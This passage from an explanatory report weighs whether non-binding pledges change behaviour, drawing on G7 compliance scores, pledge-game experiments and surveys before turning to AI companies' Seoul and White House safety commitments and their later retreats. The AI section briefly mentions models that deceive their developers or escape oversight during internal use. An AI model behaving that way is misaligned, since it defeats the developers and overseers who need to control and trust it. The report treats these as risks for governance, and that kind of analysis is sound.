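Kirton concludes from the high scores that what leaders promise at G7 summits, "their governments then do back home". One objection is that these promises were easy to keep. Promoting further discussions takes little effort, and governments were going to invest in AI anyway. None of the eight pledges required a government to test a dangerous model or restrict its release. The training programmes, which cost money and take years, scored lowest.

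The way researchers choose pledges may raise the scores further. They assessed 20 of the 148 pledges from Kananaskis and 13 of the 174 from Rio. For the G20, they prefer pledges that members can at least partly fulfil within a year. They count relevant actions taken after the summit without having to show that the pledge caused them. Downs and colleagues described this gap between compliance and depth.

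How easy a promise was to keep does not explain every score, though. In 2024 the G7 promised Ukraine about $50 billion in loans by the end of the year, to be repaid with the proceeds of frozen Russian assets, and scored 100 per cent. A much easier promise, to draw up a roadmap for trade in critical minerals, scored 31 per cent in 2026. Governments badly wanted the loans to go ahead, which may have mattered more than the difficulty.

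Compliance scores can also fall after a change of government. In December 2024 the United States scored 95 per cent on that year's G7 pledges. By the following May, four months after President Trump took office, its score on the same non-binding pledges had fallen to 75 per cent, while no other member's score fell.

### Where the findings agree and clash

Enforcement or monitoring helps in most of these studies. The Oslo researchers credit the EU's enforcement, Hoffman's team found enforcement the most promising design feature, and Köppel and Sprinz got their best results from precise treaties with monitoring. Skjærseth and colleagues add that soft institutions can also have strict verification. The view that governments carry out easy promises, binding or not, also has broad support.

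Studies disagree most sharply about whether legal force makes agreements more effective. Köppel and Sprinz found that legal force improved rivers, but they cite a 2011 study by Helmut Breitmeier, Arild Underdal and Oran Young in which binding rules raised compliance marginally at best and non-binding agreements did better at solving problems. A 1998 book edited by David Victor, Kal Raustiala and Eugene Skolnikoff also rated soft law as more effective at changing behaviour. Köppel and Sprinz suggest that the other two works got different results because they examined what governments and polluters did rather than the state of the environment. This explanation isn't fully convincing because, as Köppel and Sprinz point out, a river gets cleaner only if someone upstream pollutes less.

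Differences in what the agreements required could explain more of the conflict between these results. The 1987 North Sea declaration set goals that the binding commissions had failed to agree on, so its signatories could fall short and still do more than a modest treaty would have required. Such a declaration would score poorly in a study of compliance, but might score higher than the treaty in a study of how much behaviour changed. The river study avoids this problem by measuring pollution directly, but it covers only nine non-binding agreements, all European. Governments also chose whether each agreement in these comparisons would be binding, and those that chose binding agreements may have been the ones already willing to pay for cleaner water.

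## Experiments with pledges, and what negotiators believe about them

Experiments avoid the problem that governments choose their own agreements, because researchers assign participants to different rules at random. Economists have tested the effects of non-binding pledges on groups of students, and political scientists have run similar tests on voters. Other researchers have asked climate negotiators which pledges they believe.

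### A game with a danger point

Much of the laboratory work uses a threshold public-goods game. A public good, such as a stable climate, benefits everyone regardless of who pays for it. In the game, each player gets some money and decides how much to give to a common project. If the group gives less than a certain total, everyone loses a large sum, including players who gave generously.

Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, ran a version with 500 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany, in groups of ten. Each player could contribute up to 20 poker chips, ten costing €0.10 each and ten costing €1 each, and had the €11 needed to buy them all. Every chip contributed paid €0.05 to each of the ten players. If the group contributed fewer than 150 chips, each player lost €15. Before contributing, the players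 proposed a total for the group and pledged an amount of their own. They saw one another's pledges and knew that nobody had to keep them.

Suppose all ten players pledge 15 chips each and keep their pledges. Each player contributes ten cheap chips worth €0.10 each and five chips worth €1 each, €6 in all. The player keeps €5 and receives 150 × €0.05 = €7.50 from the project, for a total of €12.50. If one player breaks the pledge and contributes only the ten cheap chips, that player keeps €10 and receives €7.25 from the project. But the group is then five chips short, so the player loses €15 and ends up with €2.25.

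A player therefore gains nothing by breaking the pledge if the others keep theirs. But contributing nothing is also stable, because a player who expects the others to give nothing can't reach 150 chips alone. This makes the game a coordination game, in which pledges should help. Eight of the ten groups reached 150 chips, and 98 per cent of the players contributed at least as much as they had pledged.

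### When nobody knows where the danger begins

Other groups knew only the range in which the threshold lay. After they had contributed, a computerised wheel picked the exact number, with every number in the range equally likely.

If the range is 140 to 160, each chip the group contributes beyond 140 cuts the chance of the loss by one twentieth. That is worth €15/20 = €0.75 to each player, plus the usual €0.05. A player who pays €1 for a chip gets back only €0.80, although the ten players together gain €8. If the range is 145 to 155, each chip beyond 145 is worth €15/10 + €0.05 = €1.55 to its buyer, so contributing is profitable. The players are in a prisoner's dilemma when the range is wider than 15/(1 − 0.05), or about 15.8 chips.

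| Threshold | Average pledge | Average contribution | Players who gave at least what they pledged | Groups that avoided the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | 14.7 | 15.1 | 98% | 8 of 10 |
| 145 to 155 | 15.1 | 15.4 | 80% | 4 of 10 for certain; the others had a 30 to 80% chance |
| 140 to 160 | 15.1 | 11.7 | 55% | None |
| 135 to 165 | 15.4 | 11.3 | 46% | None |
| 100 to 200 | 15.8 | 7.7 | 18% | None for certain; one had a 7% chance |

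As the range widened, pledges rose slightly while contributions fell by about half. In a questionnaire after the game, most players on the safe side of the dividing line said they had used their pledges to signal what they would do. Players on the other side said they had mainly used theirs to try to get others to contribute.

Uncertainty about the size of the loss did not do the same damage. In Barrett and Dannenberg's earlier *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), groups that knew where the threshold lay still usually avoided crossing it when they were unsure how much they would lose. Negotiators seldom know where the threshold is, and they also lack the fixed odds these players had. *On the Provision of Public Goods* (2015) points out that the previous experiments on uncertain thresholds had all given players known probabilities.

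Barrett and Dannenberg conclude that when the danger point is this uncertain, fear of it will not keep governments to an agreement, and some other penalty is needed, such as the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions. At Seoul in 2024, ministers planned to identify thresholds for severe AI risk. An agreed threshold would give governments a common line to observe, but it would reproduce the incentive in the game only if they also believed that crossing it would bring a sudden loss to all of them.

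### What pledges add among unequal players

Barrett and Dannenberg let every group make pledges, so their results cannot show how the groups would have done without pledges. In *Inequality, communication and the avoidance of disastrous climate change*, Tavoni, Dannenberg and colleagues (2011) varied both pledging and wealth. Groups of six students had to collect €120 over ten rounds. If they fell short, they faced a 50 per cent chance of losing all the money they had left. In half the groups, three players were richer than the other three.

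| | Without pledges | With pledges |
|---|---|---|
| **Equal players** | 5 of 10 groups succeeded | 7 of 10 |
| **Unequal players** | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

Pledges seem to have helped most where players had to settle who would pay more. In the successful groups, the rich players tended to signal early that they would make up the difference, and the wealth gap closed as the game went on. Each condition had only ten groups, so chance could explain a good part of these differences. The players also knew the exact target, which is when pledges ought to work best.

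Pledges and other messages may do little to change players who never meant to contribute. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* describes a similar game from 2020 in which players could tell one another how they felt and how they expected the game to go. Cooperative players then kept contributing for longer when their group fell behind, but free riders, who benefit while leaving others to contribute, did not change their behavior.

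### Grading one another's pledges

Barrett and Dannenberg (2016), in *An Experimental Investigation into ‘Pledge and Review’ in Climate Negotiations*, tested whether reviews like those under the Paris Agreement change behaviour. They put 195 students into groups of five and gave each student 5 cheap chips and 15 expensive ones. A group that contributed 50 chips or fewer was certain to cross a threshold that cost each player €20. Above 50 chips, the risk fell steadily, reaching zero at 100, the most a group could give. An expensive chip above the fiftieth was worth €0.45 to its buyer, less than it cost, so the game was a prisoner's dilemma.

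The players set a group target, made pledges and contributed in two stages. In three of the four conditions, they also graded one another on the German school scale, from 1 (very good) to 6 (insufficient). They gave the grades after the pledges, between the two contribution stages, or at the end, depending on the condition. The grades did not affect anyone's payment.

Reviews raised targets and pledges more reliably than contributions. Targets were significantly higher when the review came straight after the pledges or at the end, and pledges were somewhat higher in all three review conditions. Contributions barely changed when the review came early or midway. When it came at the end, they were 19 per cent higher than without a review, which lowered the average risk of catastrophe from 84 to 62 per cent. That difference was borderline significant (p = 0.112). Players had no decisions left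 to make after the final review, so if the effect was real, it came from knowing the others would judge them.

Players who pledged little gave little, but those who pledged a lot did not always give a lot. Of the 39 groups, 11 contributed at least 75 chips, which gave them a better than even chance of escaping, and 6 contributed so little that they were sure to fail. The 11 successful groups had one free rider in total in the first stage, while the 6 failing groups averaged more than 1.5 each. When cooperative players saw someone holding back, they cut their own contributions in the second stage.

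The players also graded themselves more generously than they graded each other. In the final review, where lower grades were better, they gave themselves an average of 2.4 and received an average of 3.6 from the rest of the group. This is a reason to be cautious about progress reports that governments write on themselves, as they did at the nuclear security summits.

A laboratory experiment published in 2021 produced results more favourable to pledge and review. Pledges took effect only if all the players accepted the whole set, and they improved results under every condition tested. The researchers suggest that this procedure could let cooperative players find out, at no risk, whether their partners would cooperate too. Governments lack this protection under the Paris Agreement, because each one's target stands whether or not the others think it adequate.

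### What students can show about states

Students in Magdeburg risk only a few euros each, so the number of chips they buy does not indicate how much carbon governments will cut. Barrett and Dannenberg accept that laboratory experiments cannot predict the effects of the Paris Agreement. Researchers can compare the same game with and without a review, but the comparison applies to states only if they would respond in the same direction to the same change in incentives.

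Some features of the games made cooperation easier than it is for governments. Players saw exactly how many chips everyone had contributed, while governments state their climate targets in different units and from different base years. The groups were also small, with five or ten members. And the games had no equivalent of industries moving from countries that cut emissions to countries that do not.

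Other features made cooperation harder. In both of Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments, anonymous strangers played for real money but only once, so nobody could respond later to a broken pledge, as governments can.

The sharp fall in contributions between the ranges of ten and twenty chips is the most convincing of these results, because Barrett and Dannenberg had calculated in advance where it should occur. The gain from reviewing players at the end was measured by comparing ten groups with ten others. Dannenberg co-wrote all three main studies, so they are not fully independent.

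### Do voters care about a broken pledge?

The games leave out domestic politics, which might give a non-binding pledge much of its force. Tingley and Tomz (2022), in *The Effects of Naming and Shaming on Public Support for Compliance*, asked 2,884 American adults to imagine that the United States had joined the Paris Agreement and promised to cut emissions by 25 per cent. Some then read that the government had passed no new laws, others that it had cut emissions by 5 per cent, and others that it had made the full cut. Half of the participants also read that many countries had said the United States should be ashamed of itself. The table gives the share who approved of what the government had done.

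| What the government did | No foreign criticism | Foreign criticism |
|---|---|---|
| Passed no new laws | 17% | 16% |
| Cut emissions by 5% | 64% | 42% |
| Cut emissions by 25% | 73% | 70% |

Without criticism, a small cut won the government most of the approval available, and keeping the whole promise added only 9 points. If other countries criticised the United States only when it fell short, keeping the whole promise added about 30 points. Criticism made almost no difference when the government had done nothing, because few people approved of inaction anyway.

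The government could also reduce the damage by responding to the criticism. When it apologised and promised to do more, the loss of approval for the 5 per cent cut shrank from 22 points to 8. Telling other countries to stop meddling reduced the loss only to 16. Democrats reacted more strongly to the criticism than Republicans, but approval of the small cut fell by 15 points even among Republicans. In a later survey, it made little difference whether the critics were American allies.

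These are estimates of what shaming could do if voters heard about it. Everyone in the groups assigned to see criticism read it, whereas many real voters would never notice a foreign minister's complaint about a missed target. Tingley and Tomz also asked whether people approved of a policy, and that approval may have little effect on how they vote.

A pledge can shift opinion before anyone breaks it. In *International commitments and domestic opinion*, Tingley and Tomz (2019) asked Americans to choose between a 25 per cent cut in emissions, costing each household $32 a month, and a 10 per cent cut, costing $10 a month.

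| What the government had pledged | Share who preferred the 25% cut |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 36% |
| A 10% cut | 28% |
| A 25% cut | 65% |
| A 30% cut | 57% |

The modest pledge did worse than no pledge, apparently because it made the modest policy look sufficient. This supports critics who say a weak declaration can do harm, at least when the alternative is a more ambitious policy that some people already favour. When the alternative was doing nothing, the modest pledge raised support for both cuts.

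Tingley and Tomz also came close to testing legal force. They told some participants, chosen at random, that the Paris Agreement had no legal or economic penalties for broken promises. The information made no difference. That could mean people care about a promise whether or not anyone can enforce it, but the participants who weren't told may have assumed there were no penalties. No one in the survey read about a version of the agreement with penalties.

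### How wording affects what states adopt

Outside the laboratory, it is hard to tell whether firm wording works, because negotiators usually save vague wording for subjects on which they disagree. If states then do little about those subjects, either the disagreement or the vague wording could be the reason. Linos and Pegram (2016), in *The Language of Compromise in International Agreements*, found a case that largely avoids this problem.

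In 1991 a small group of human rights practitioners met in Paris and wrote standards, in a couple of days, for national human rights institutions, the public bodies that monitor a government's conduct. According to the political science website Good Authority, governments had almost no chance to weaken the text. Two years later the UN General Assembly adopted these Paris Principles unchanged in a non-binding resolution. The text mixed firm and flexible wording for reasons that had little to do with what governments would accept.

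Linos and Pegram compared the text with 22 features of the institutions in 107 countries. Democracies and authoritarian states both followed the firm terms closely. Authoritarian states did less or nothing on tasks that the text described flexibly, and flexible wording appeared to work no better than leaving the task out.

Under one of the flexible provisions, an institution "may" hear complaints from the public. In *What Works in Human Rights Institutions?*, Linos and Pegram (2017) found that this power was particularly useful in making institutions effective, because it won them broad support. The drafters had therefore made one of the most valuable features optional. The later study also found that formal safeguards helped institutions under authoritarian governments, so the firm terms had a practical effect.

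This is among the best evidence that a text without legal force can change what states do. But creating an office is fairly cheap, and outsiders can read its founding law. An international association of these institutions also grades them against the principles, and those with the top grade can speak at the UN Human Rights Council. Firm wording might achieve less where compliance costs more or is harder to see.

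### Which pledges negotiators believe

David Victor, Marcel Lumkowsky and Astrid Dannenberg surveyed more than 800 diplomats and scientists who had registered for the UN climate conferences. They asked how ambitious each country's Paris pledge was relative to its economic strength, and how likely the country was to keep it. In Brookings' *Success of the Paris Agreement hinges on the credibility of national climate goals*, they report that respondents considered the most ambitious pledges the most credible.

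UC San Diego's *Will Paris Succeed?* reports that Europe ranked first for both ambition and credibility, followed by China, Australia, South Africa and India. The United States and Brazil ranked last for credibility. Dannenberg told Inside Climate News, in *Is the Paris Agreement Working?*, that the team had expected the opposite, that more ambitious pledges would seem less credible. The result is evidence against the concern that governments facing no penalty will make ambitious pledges they don't intend to keep.

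Good institutions explained credibility better than any other factor the team examined. Respondents trusted countries with stable governments that could maintain a policy for years. Dependence on fossil fuel income and exposure to climate damage had no significant effect. Respondents also expected China and other non-democracies to keep their pledges, partly because some had promised less and partly because their administrations could carry out complicated policies.

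The survey measured beliefs, and some respondents were officials with reason to flatter their own governments, though the team promised anonymity to limit this. Respondents who admired a government might also have rated it highly on both ambition and credibility, which would produce a link between the two even if none existed. The survey closed in 2020, under President Trump, and the American score reflected that. But respondents' doubts about the United States look reasonable now that it has left the Paris Agreement a second time.

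People who design the pledges describe the relationship differently. In *Strategic objectives underpin national climate pledges*, Fransen and Meckling (2026) interviewed 40 policymakers and experts who had worked on national targets, including ministers and heads of delegation. The interviewees saw a clear trade-off. Concern for credibility pulled targets down towards what the country could safely achieve, while aims such as gaining status, setting an example or attracting climate finance pushed them up. One interviewee recalled hints that an ambitious target would bring in a large sum.

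Both findings can be true. A government with strong institutions can promise more than a weak one and still be believed, so across countries, more ambitious pledges are also more credible. Within each country, raising the target may still make failure more likely.

Fransen and Meckling also found that credibility mattered more to the less democratic governments in their small sample, although theory had led them to expect the reverse. The interviews suggest elections may be the reason. An interviewee from a democracy described a president's attitude to a 2030 target as "I'm not going to be held accountable if it doesn't work". An interviewee from a one-party state said its leaders probably expected to be in power in 2050 and so had to be sure they could deliver. Some democratic governments used the pledge to constrain their successors. Officials in Costa Rica expected the next administration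 to want a different climate policy and could not get a law passed in time, so they registered their commitments internationally to give the commitments some protection.

Negotiators also disagree about how to deal with countries that fall short of their pledges. Victor and Dannenberg's team later asked about public criticism and about trade measures linked to climate performance. UC San Diego's *Naming and shaming can be effective to get countries to act* reports that respondents from rich countries with strong institutions, especially in Europe, were the most likely to consider trade measures legitimate and useful. Respondents from other countries considered them less legitimate, less effective, and riskier for cooperation on climate and other subjects.

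## Whether companies kept the AI pledges of 2023 and 2024

Private companies build nearly all frontier AI models, and they made more specific promises than governments did. They made one set of promises to the White House in 2023 and another at the Seoul summit in May 2024, neither of which was legally binding. Researchers and campaigners have since compared both sets with what the companies published.

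### What the companies promised

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, agreed to eight voluntary commitments with the Biden administration. Eight more joined that September and Apple followed in July 2024. They promised to:

- test their models for dangerous abilities;
- share information about risks with governments and one another;
- protect unreleased model weights, the learned numbers that a thief could copy to run the model;
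- reward outsiders who find flaws;
- help people recognise AI-generated content;
- report what their models can and cannot do;
- research risks to society;
- work on problems such as climate change and cancer.

The July text covered only models more powerful than any already released, so a company behind the leaders could sign it without having to do anything until it built such a model.

AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a database copy of the Seoul text, lists 16 companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu.ai. One paragraph repeats the eight White House commitments almost point by point, and the rest is new. Each company agreed to assess its models before deploying them and to set thresholds at which a severe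 risk would be intolerable unless adequately reduced. It also agreed to explain how it would keep risks below those thresholds and what it would do if a model reached one. The company promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if nothing could keep the risks below the thresholds.

The companies had to publish all this in a safety framework by the Paris summit, which opened on 10 February 2025. This gave outsiders a specific document and a deadline to check, neither of which the Bletchley Declaration had provided. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) shows that companies were still joining in the week before the deadline.

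The text also gave companies wide discretion. Each company chose its own thresholds, much as each country chooses its own target under the Paris Agreement. Companies could withhold details that would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information, and their approaches could "evolve in the future" if they announced the changes and gave reasons.

### Who published a framework

After the deadline, the Midas Project (2025), an American watchdog group, used its Seoul Commitment Tracker to check whether each of the 16 companies had publicly fulfilled every component of the promise. Ten had not, including Meta, xAI and Mistral. According to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, the tracker found that six companies had met the commitments, four had partly met them and six had fallen short.

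The Midas Project gave six companies an F, and its highest grade was Anthropic's B-. A company could therefore keep the promise with a mediocre framework. The group found the thresholds vague in every framework, including those of OpenAI and Microsoft, although it credited several companies with addressing biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that deceive their developers. The grades are one campaign group's judgement, but anyone could easily check whether a framework existed.

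Some of the new documents added conditions that are not in the Seoul text. Google said in its February 2025 framework that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones. Meta promised to protect its most dangerous models from theft as far as was "commercially practicable".

More companies published safety frameworks in 2025. The *Second key update* (2025) to the International AI Safety Report, republished by the Australian Department of Industry, counts 12 that did so but describes implementation as mixed. The *AI Safety Index* (2025) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, welcomes the frameworks from Meta and xAI as meaningful steps. However, it rates Meta's trigger for safeguards as too high and says xAI does not explain what would happen if a model crossed one of its thresholds.

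The next edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers nine companies, seven of which signed at Seoul. A panel of independent experts graded the companies on the evidence available up to 3 June 2026.

| Company | Signed at Seoul | Published a framework | Grade for safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | B- |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | C |
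| Meta | Yes | Yes | C- |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | D |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | Yes | No | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | No | D- |
| DeepSeek | No | No | F |
| Mistral | Yes | No | F |

Nearly sixteen months after the deadline, Z.ai and Mistral still had no framework. Neither faced any formal penalty.

The published frameworks also define severe risk differently. Anthropic's compliance document sets the threshold at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from one incident, and xAI's sets it at more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion of damage. OpenAI's threshold is thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. An accident that killed 500 people would exceed Anthropic's and xAI's thresholds but not OpenAI's. Under the Seoul text, outsiders should be able to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold, but they seldom can, because most of the thresholds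 for individual capabilities have no numbers.

The companies also leave authority over safety decisions loosely defined. OpenAI's leaders can overrule the internal group that advises on safety. The Future of Life Institute says it is unclear which body at Google DeepMind could stop a release without senior executives' agreement.

### Scores on the White House commitments

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies that had signed by July 2024. They broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the wording of the commitments. The promise to protect model weights, for example, became three indicators, covering cybersecurity for the weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff have access. A company got a point only if its own public documents, published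 by the end of 2024, showed it had done what the indicator described.

The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent (equivalent to 25 of the 30 indicators), and Apple lowest, at 13 per cent (equivalent to four). OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon had the six highest scores, all at least 60 per cent. These six companies also made up the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's safety body. Early signatories tended to score higher than late ones.

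Protection of model weights was the weakest area, with an average of 17 per cent. Eleven companies scored zero:

- Adobe
- Apple
- Cohere
- IBM
- Inflection
- Meta
- Nvidia
- Palantir
- Salesforce
- Scale AI
- Stability AI

This score is hard to interpret, though it looks alarming because stolen weights cannot be recalled. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to report publicly, and companies have good reason to keep their security arrangements secret. Some of the eleven companies also build few models of their own. Wang and colleagues accept that a company may have kept a promise without publishing proof, and they fault the White House for asking companies with very different businesses to sign the same list.

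These scores are far below those for the G7's AI pledges, partly because Wang's team credited only what a company had documented itself. The companies had also promised things that are harder to prove. For example, a company can't show that it has secured its model weights without revealing something about its defences.

### Late and missing safety reports

Several disputes in 2025 concerned the safety reports that companies publish when they release a model. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March and published its first safety information on the model about three weeks later. It said the first release had been experimental. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed a letter accusing Google of breaking the Seoul commitments, and Google replied that it was keeping them. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a safety report, saying it was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in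 July and published its report in August. Before the report came out, an adviser to xAI said the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities but had not yet shared the results.

xAI was late with its framework as well. It put out a draft in time for the Paris summit, promised a revised version within three months and took six.

None of this clearly breached the Seoul commitments. The companies had promised to report on their models' capabilities and limitations, but not by any particular point in a release, and each could dispute which of its models counted as frontier AI. The promised framework did have a deadline, and some companies clearly missed it.

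### Retreats from the promise to pause

Anthropic had made the best-known promise to pause training. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, defined levels of capability and the safeguards each would need. Anthropic said this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if the models' capabilities exceeded what the safeguards could handle, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Under the policy, Anthropic put stricter protections on its new model, Claude Opus 4, in May 2025 because it could not rule out that the model would help someone make chemical or biological weapons.

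On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy and dropped the promise. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates recommendations for the whole industry from what the company will do alone. Anthropic commits to a roadmap of safety goals and to regular risk reports on its models, with outside review of some reports. It does not commit to following the industry recommendations on its own. When deciding whether to go ahead with a model, it may now consider how its safeguards compare with competitors'. If that comparison plays a major part in the decision, the board and a separate trust that oversees the company must approve.

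Anthropic gave several reasons for narrowing its safety pledge. The company argued in its announcement that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (quoted in Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told TIME it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Firstpost relays a statement that also blamed the lack of effective regulation.

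A hypothetical example illustrates the argument that a company raises the risk of disaster by pausing alone. If a careful company and a careless one are equally likely to build the next dangerous model, and the chance of disaster is 4 per cent if the careful one builds it and 12 per cent if the careless one does, the overall risk is 8 per cent. If the careful company pauses, the careless one builds the model and the risk rises to 12 per cent. But if the pause shames the careless company into better safeguards, or prompts governments to act, and the risk from its model falls below 8 per cent, pausing is safer. The argument also assumes that the company making it is the careful one, which any company can believe about itself.

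Whether Anthropic broke the promises it made at Seoul depends on which sentence of the text one reads. It promised not to develop a model whose risks it could not keep below its thresholds, but it also reserved the right to change its approach if it published its reasons, and it did publish them. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments, and that some of them concluded that no laboratory's safety promises are worth much.

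Anthropic has kept at least one promise under the new policy. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that in October 2026 the company finished an automated system for finding ways around its safeguards on biological weapons, nearly three months before the target date. Anthropic set that goal itself and judged whether it had met it. The company has also changed the policy often, and says it issued four further versions by July 2026.

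Other companies had also loosened their commitments. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 lets it adjust its safeguards if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable ones. Before doing so, OpenAI must acknowledge the change publicly and conclude that the overall risk of severe harm will not rise, and it must keep its protections stronger than the competitor's. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute found that Google DeepMind had in effect cancelled the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework and that Meta had also weakened its framework. One reviewer blamed Anthropic's retreat for undermining "safety frameworks across the board", though OpenAI's change came ten months earlier. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) described the institute's index as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had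 a durable replacement.

These changes fit the prisoner's dilemma, and so do the companies' proposals for a joint pause. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind all backed the option of slowing or pausing development. They set similar conditions, requiring several companies in several countries, including the United States and China, to stop at the same time on terms that each could verify. Nobody specified what would trigger the pause, what would end it or who would decide.

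### Releases that companies did hold back

Companies have sometimes delayed or restricted models when no rule required it. In July 2025 OpenAI postponed a model whose weights it planned to publish. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the model needed more safety tests because weights cannot be taken back once they are public. OpenAI released the model a few weeks later. In 2026 Anthropic restricted access to its Mythos model, which could find and exploit previously unknown software flaws without human help.

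On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company would hold back its next frontier model for six weeks. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that Anthropic wanted time to strengthen protections against unauthorised hacking. Amodei said he could extend the delay if he was not satisfied with progress by January. According to Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, his broader reason was to let safety and security measures keep up with the pace of development. His essay also proposes principles for legislation.

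Anthropic held back a model nine months after it had dropped the promise to do so. A sceptic can reply that the company chose the length of the delay and can end it at any time. The announcement also concerned general release, whereas the old promise had covered training. The financial cost of the delay may have been lower than companies tend to assume. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares jumped on the news, although one day's trading cannot show what customers will do if a rival releases a better model during the delay. Nolan also reports growing criticism from AI safety advocates who had once been the company's allies, which gave it another reason to act.

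The US government can stop a model's release without relying on the company's pledges. Anthropic put Fable 5, a model with added safeguards, on general sale in June 2026. Within days, the Commerce Department ordered it suspended under export-control rules, citing national security.

### What companies would have done anyway

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, three of the most capable developers, already had something like a safety framework when they signed at Seoul. *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, a blog post from May 2024, identifies all three as having one and criticizes how little anyone checked what those documents said or whether the companies followed them. Anthropic's framework dated from September 2023 and OpenAI's from that December, while Google DeepMind published its own only four days before the summit. If all three are among the six companies that met the commitments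 in full, the pledge can have produced at most three complete new frameworks by the deadline, along with some partial ones.

The timing is the best evidence that the pledge led companies to publish safety frameworks. Meta published its first framework a week before the Paris summit, and xAI released a draft as the summit opened. Both companies had gone years without such a document, so they are unlikely to have finished one in the same fortnight by chance. The deadline mattered, as deadlines had for the sulphur and landmine declarations.

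The pledge may also have influenced companies that did not sign it. Zhipu was the only Chinese company to sign at Seoul, but other Chinese developers, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, later made a domestic pledge. The Carnegie Endowment found strong similarities between the two texts, including promises to test for severe threats and to be open about what models can do. All three Chinese companies in the 2026 index have signed the domestic pledge, but none has published a framework.

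After mid-2025, the effect of the pledges is hard to separate from the effect of the law. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI policy research institute GovAI, credits the early frameworks with providing a foundation for rules in California, New York and the European Union. Those rules then gave companies a reason to publish fuller documents, as the Future of Life Institute observed when compliance deadlines approached. Anthropic now keeps its voluntary policy separate from its legal compliance framework, which uses the 50-death threshold found in American state statutes. A good framework in 2026 is therefore weak evidence that a 2024 pledge was still influencing the company that made it.

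There is little evidence that the Seoul commitments led any company to pause development. No company is known to have abandoned a model because it could not keep the risks below its published thresholds. This could be because no model came close to the thresholds, or because companies set them too high to restrict development.

### What published documents leave out

All of these scores rest mainly on what companies chose to publish. A company with excellent security may score zero because its cautious legal department discloses little, while another may score highly for a well-written policy that its engineers ignore. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it cannot verify individual claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. It did not try to assess how much companies spend on protecting their model weights, because they rarely disclose it.

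The institute sent the companies a questionnaire to fill some of the gaps, and five of the nine answered. It relied on Anthropic's answer to record most of that company's promised safeguards as fully in operation. Such self-assessments may be generous, as they were in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment. Other answers were less flattering, such as OpenAI's statement that it had no written requirement to notify any outside body of serious incidents.

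Published reports can also come too late. Companies use new models internally before they sell them, and a model that can escape oversight or help with a cyberattack is dangerous as soon as that internal use begins. OpenAI was the only company to disclose how its outside testing related to internal use, and it said the testing finished only after a period of broad use by its own staff.

Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would count as keeping them, and that companies report within about six months on what they changed as a result. That would make silence easier to interpret, but outsiders would still depend on the company's account. Amodei's essay proposes inspectors inside the company, who would not depend on that account. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, describes them as evaluators with "employee-like access".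 They could see whether staff had skipped a test or raised a threshold shortly before a model reached it.

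## AI pledges that became law

Since the Seoul summit, lawmakers in the European Union, South Korea and three American states have imposed duties on frontier developers that overlap with the companies' pledges there, without needing a treaty. The pledges seem to have done well on the fourth measure of durability, whether binding rules follow, although some of these laws were well advanced before any company signed at Seoul, and the American states left out the most demanding promise.

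### What the laws require

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, obliges developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate the models, assess and reduce their risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act gives few details, so independent experts drafted a Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Companies can show that they comply with the Act by signing the code or by other means. The Commission notes that the code's chapter on safety and security is relevant only to the few companies with the most advanced models, and the chapter's drafters expected 5 to 15 such companies. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the duties took effect for new models on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. It can now fine a company up to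 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

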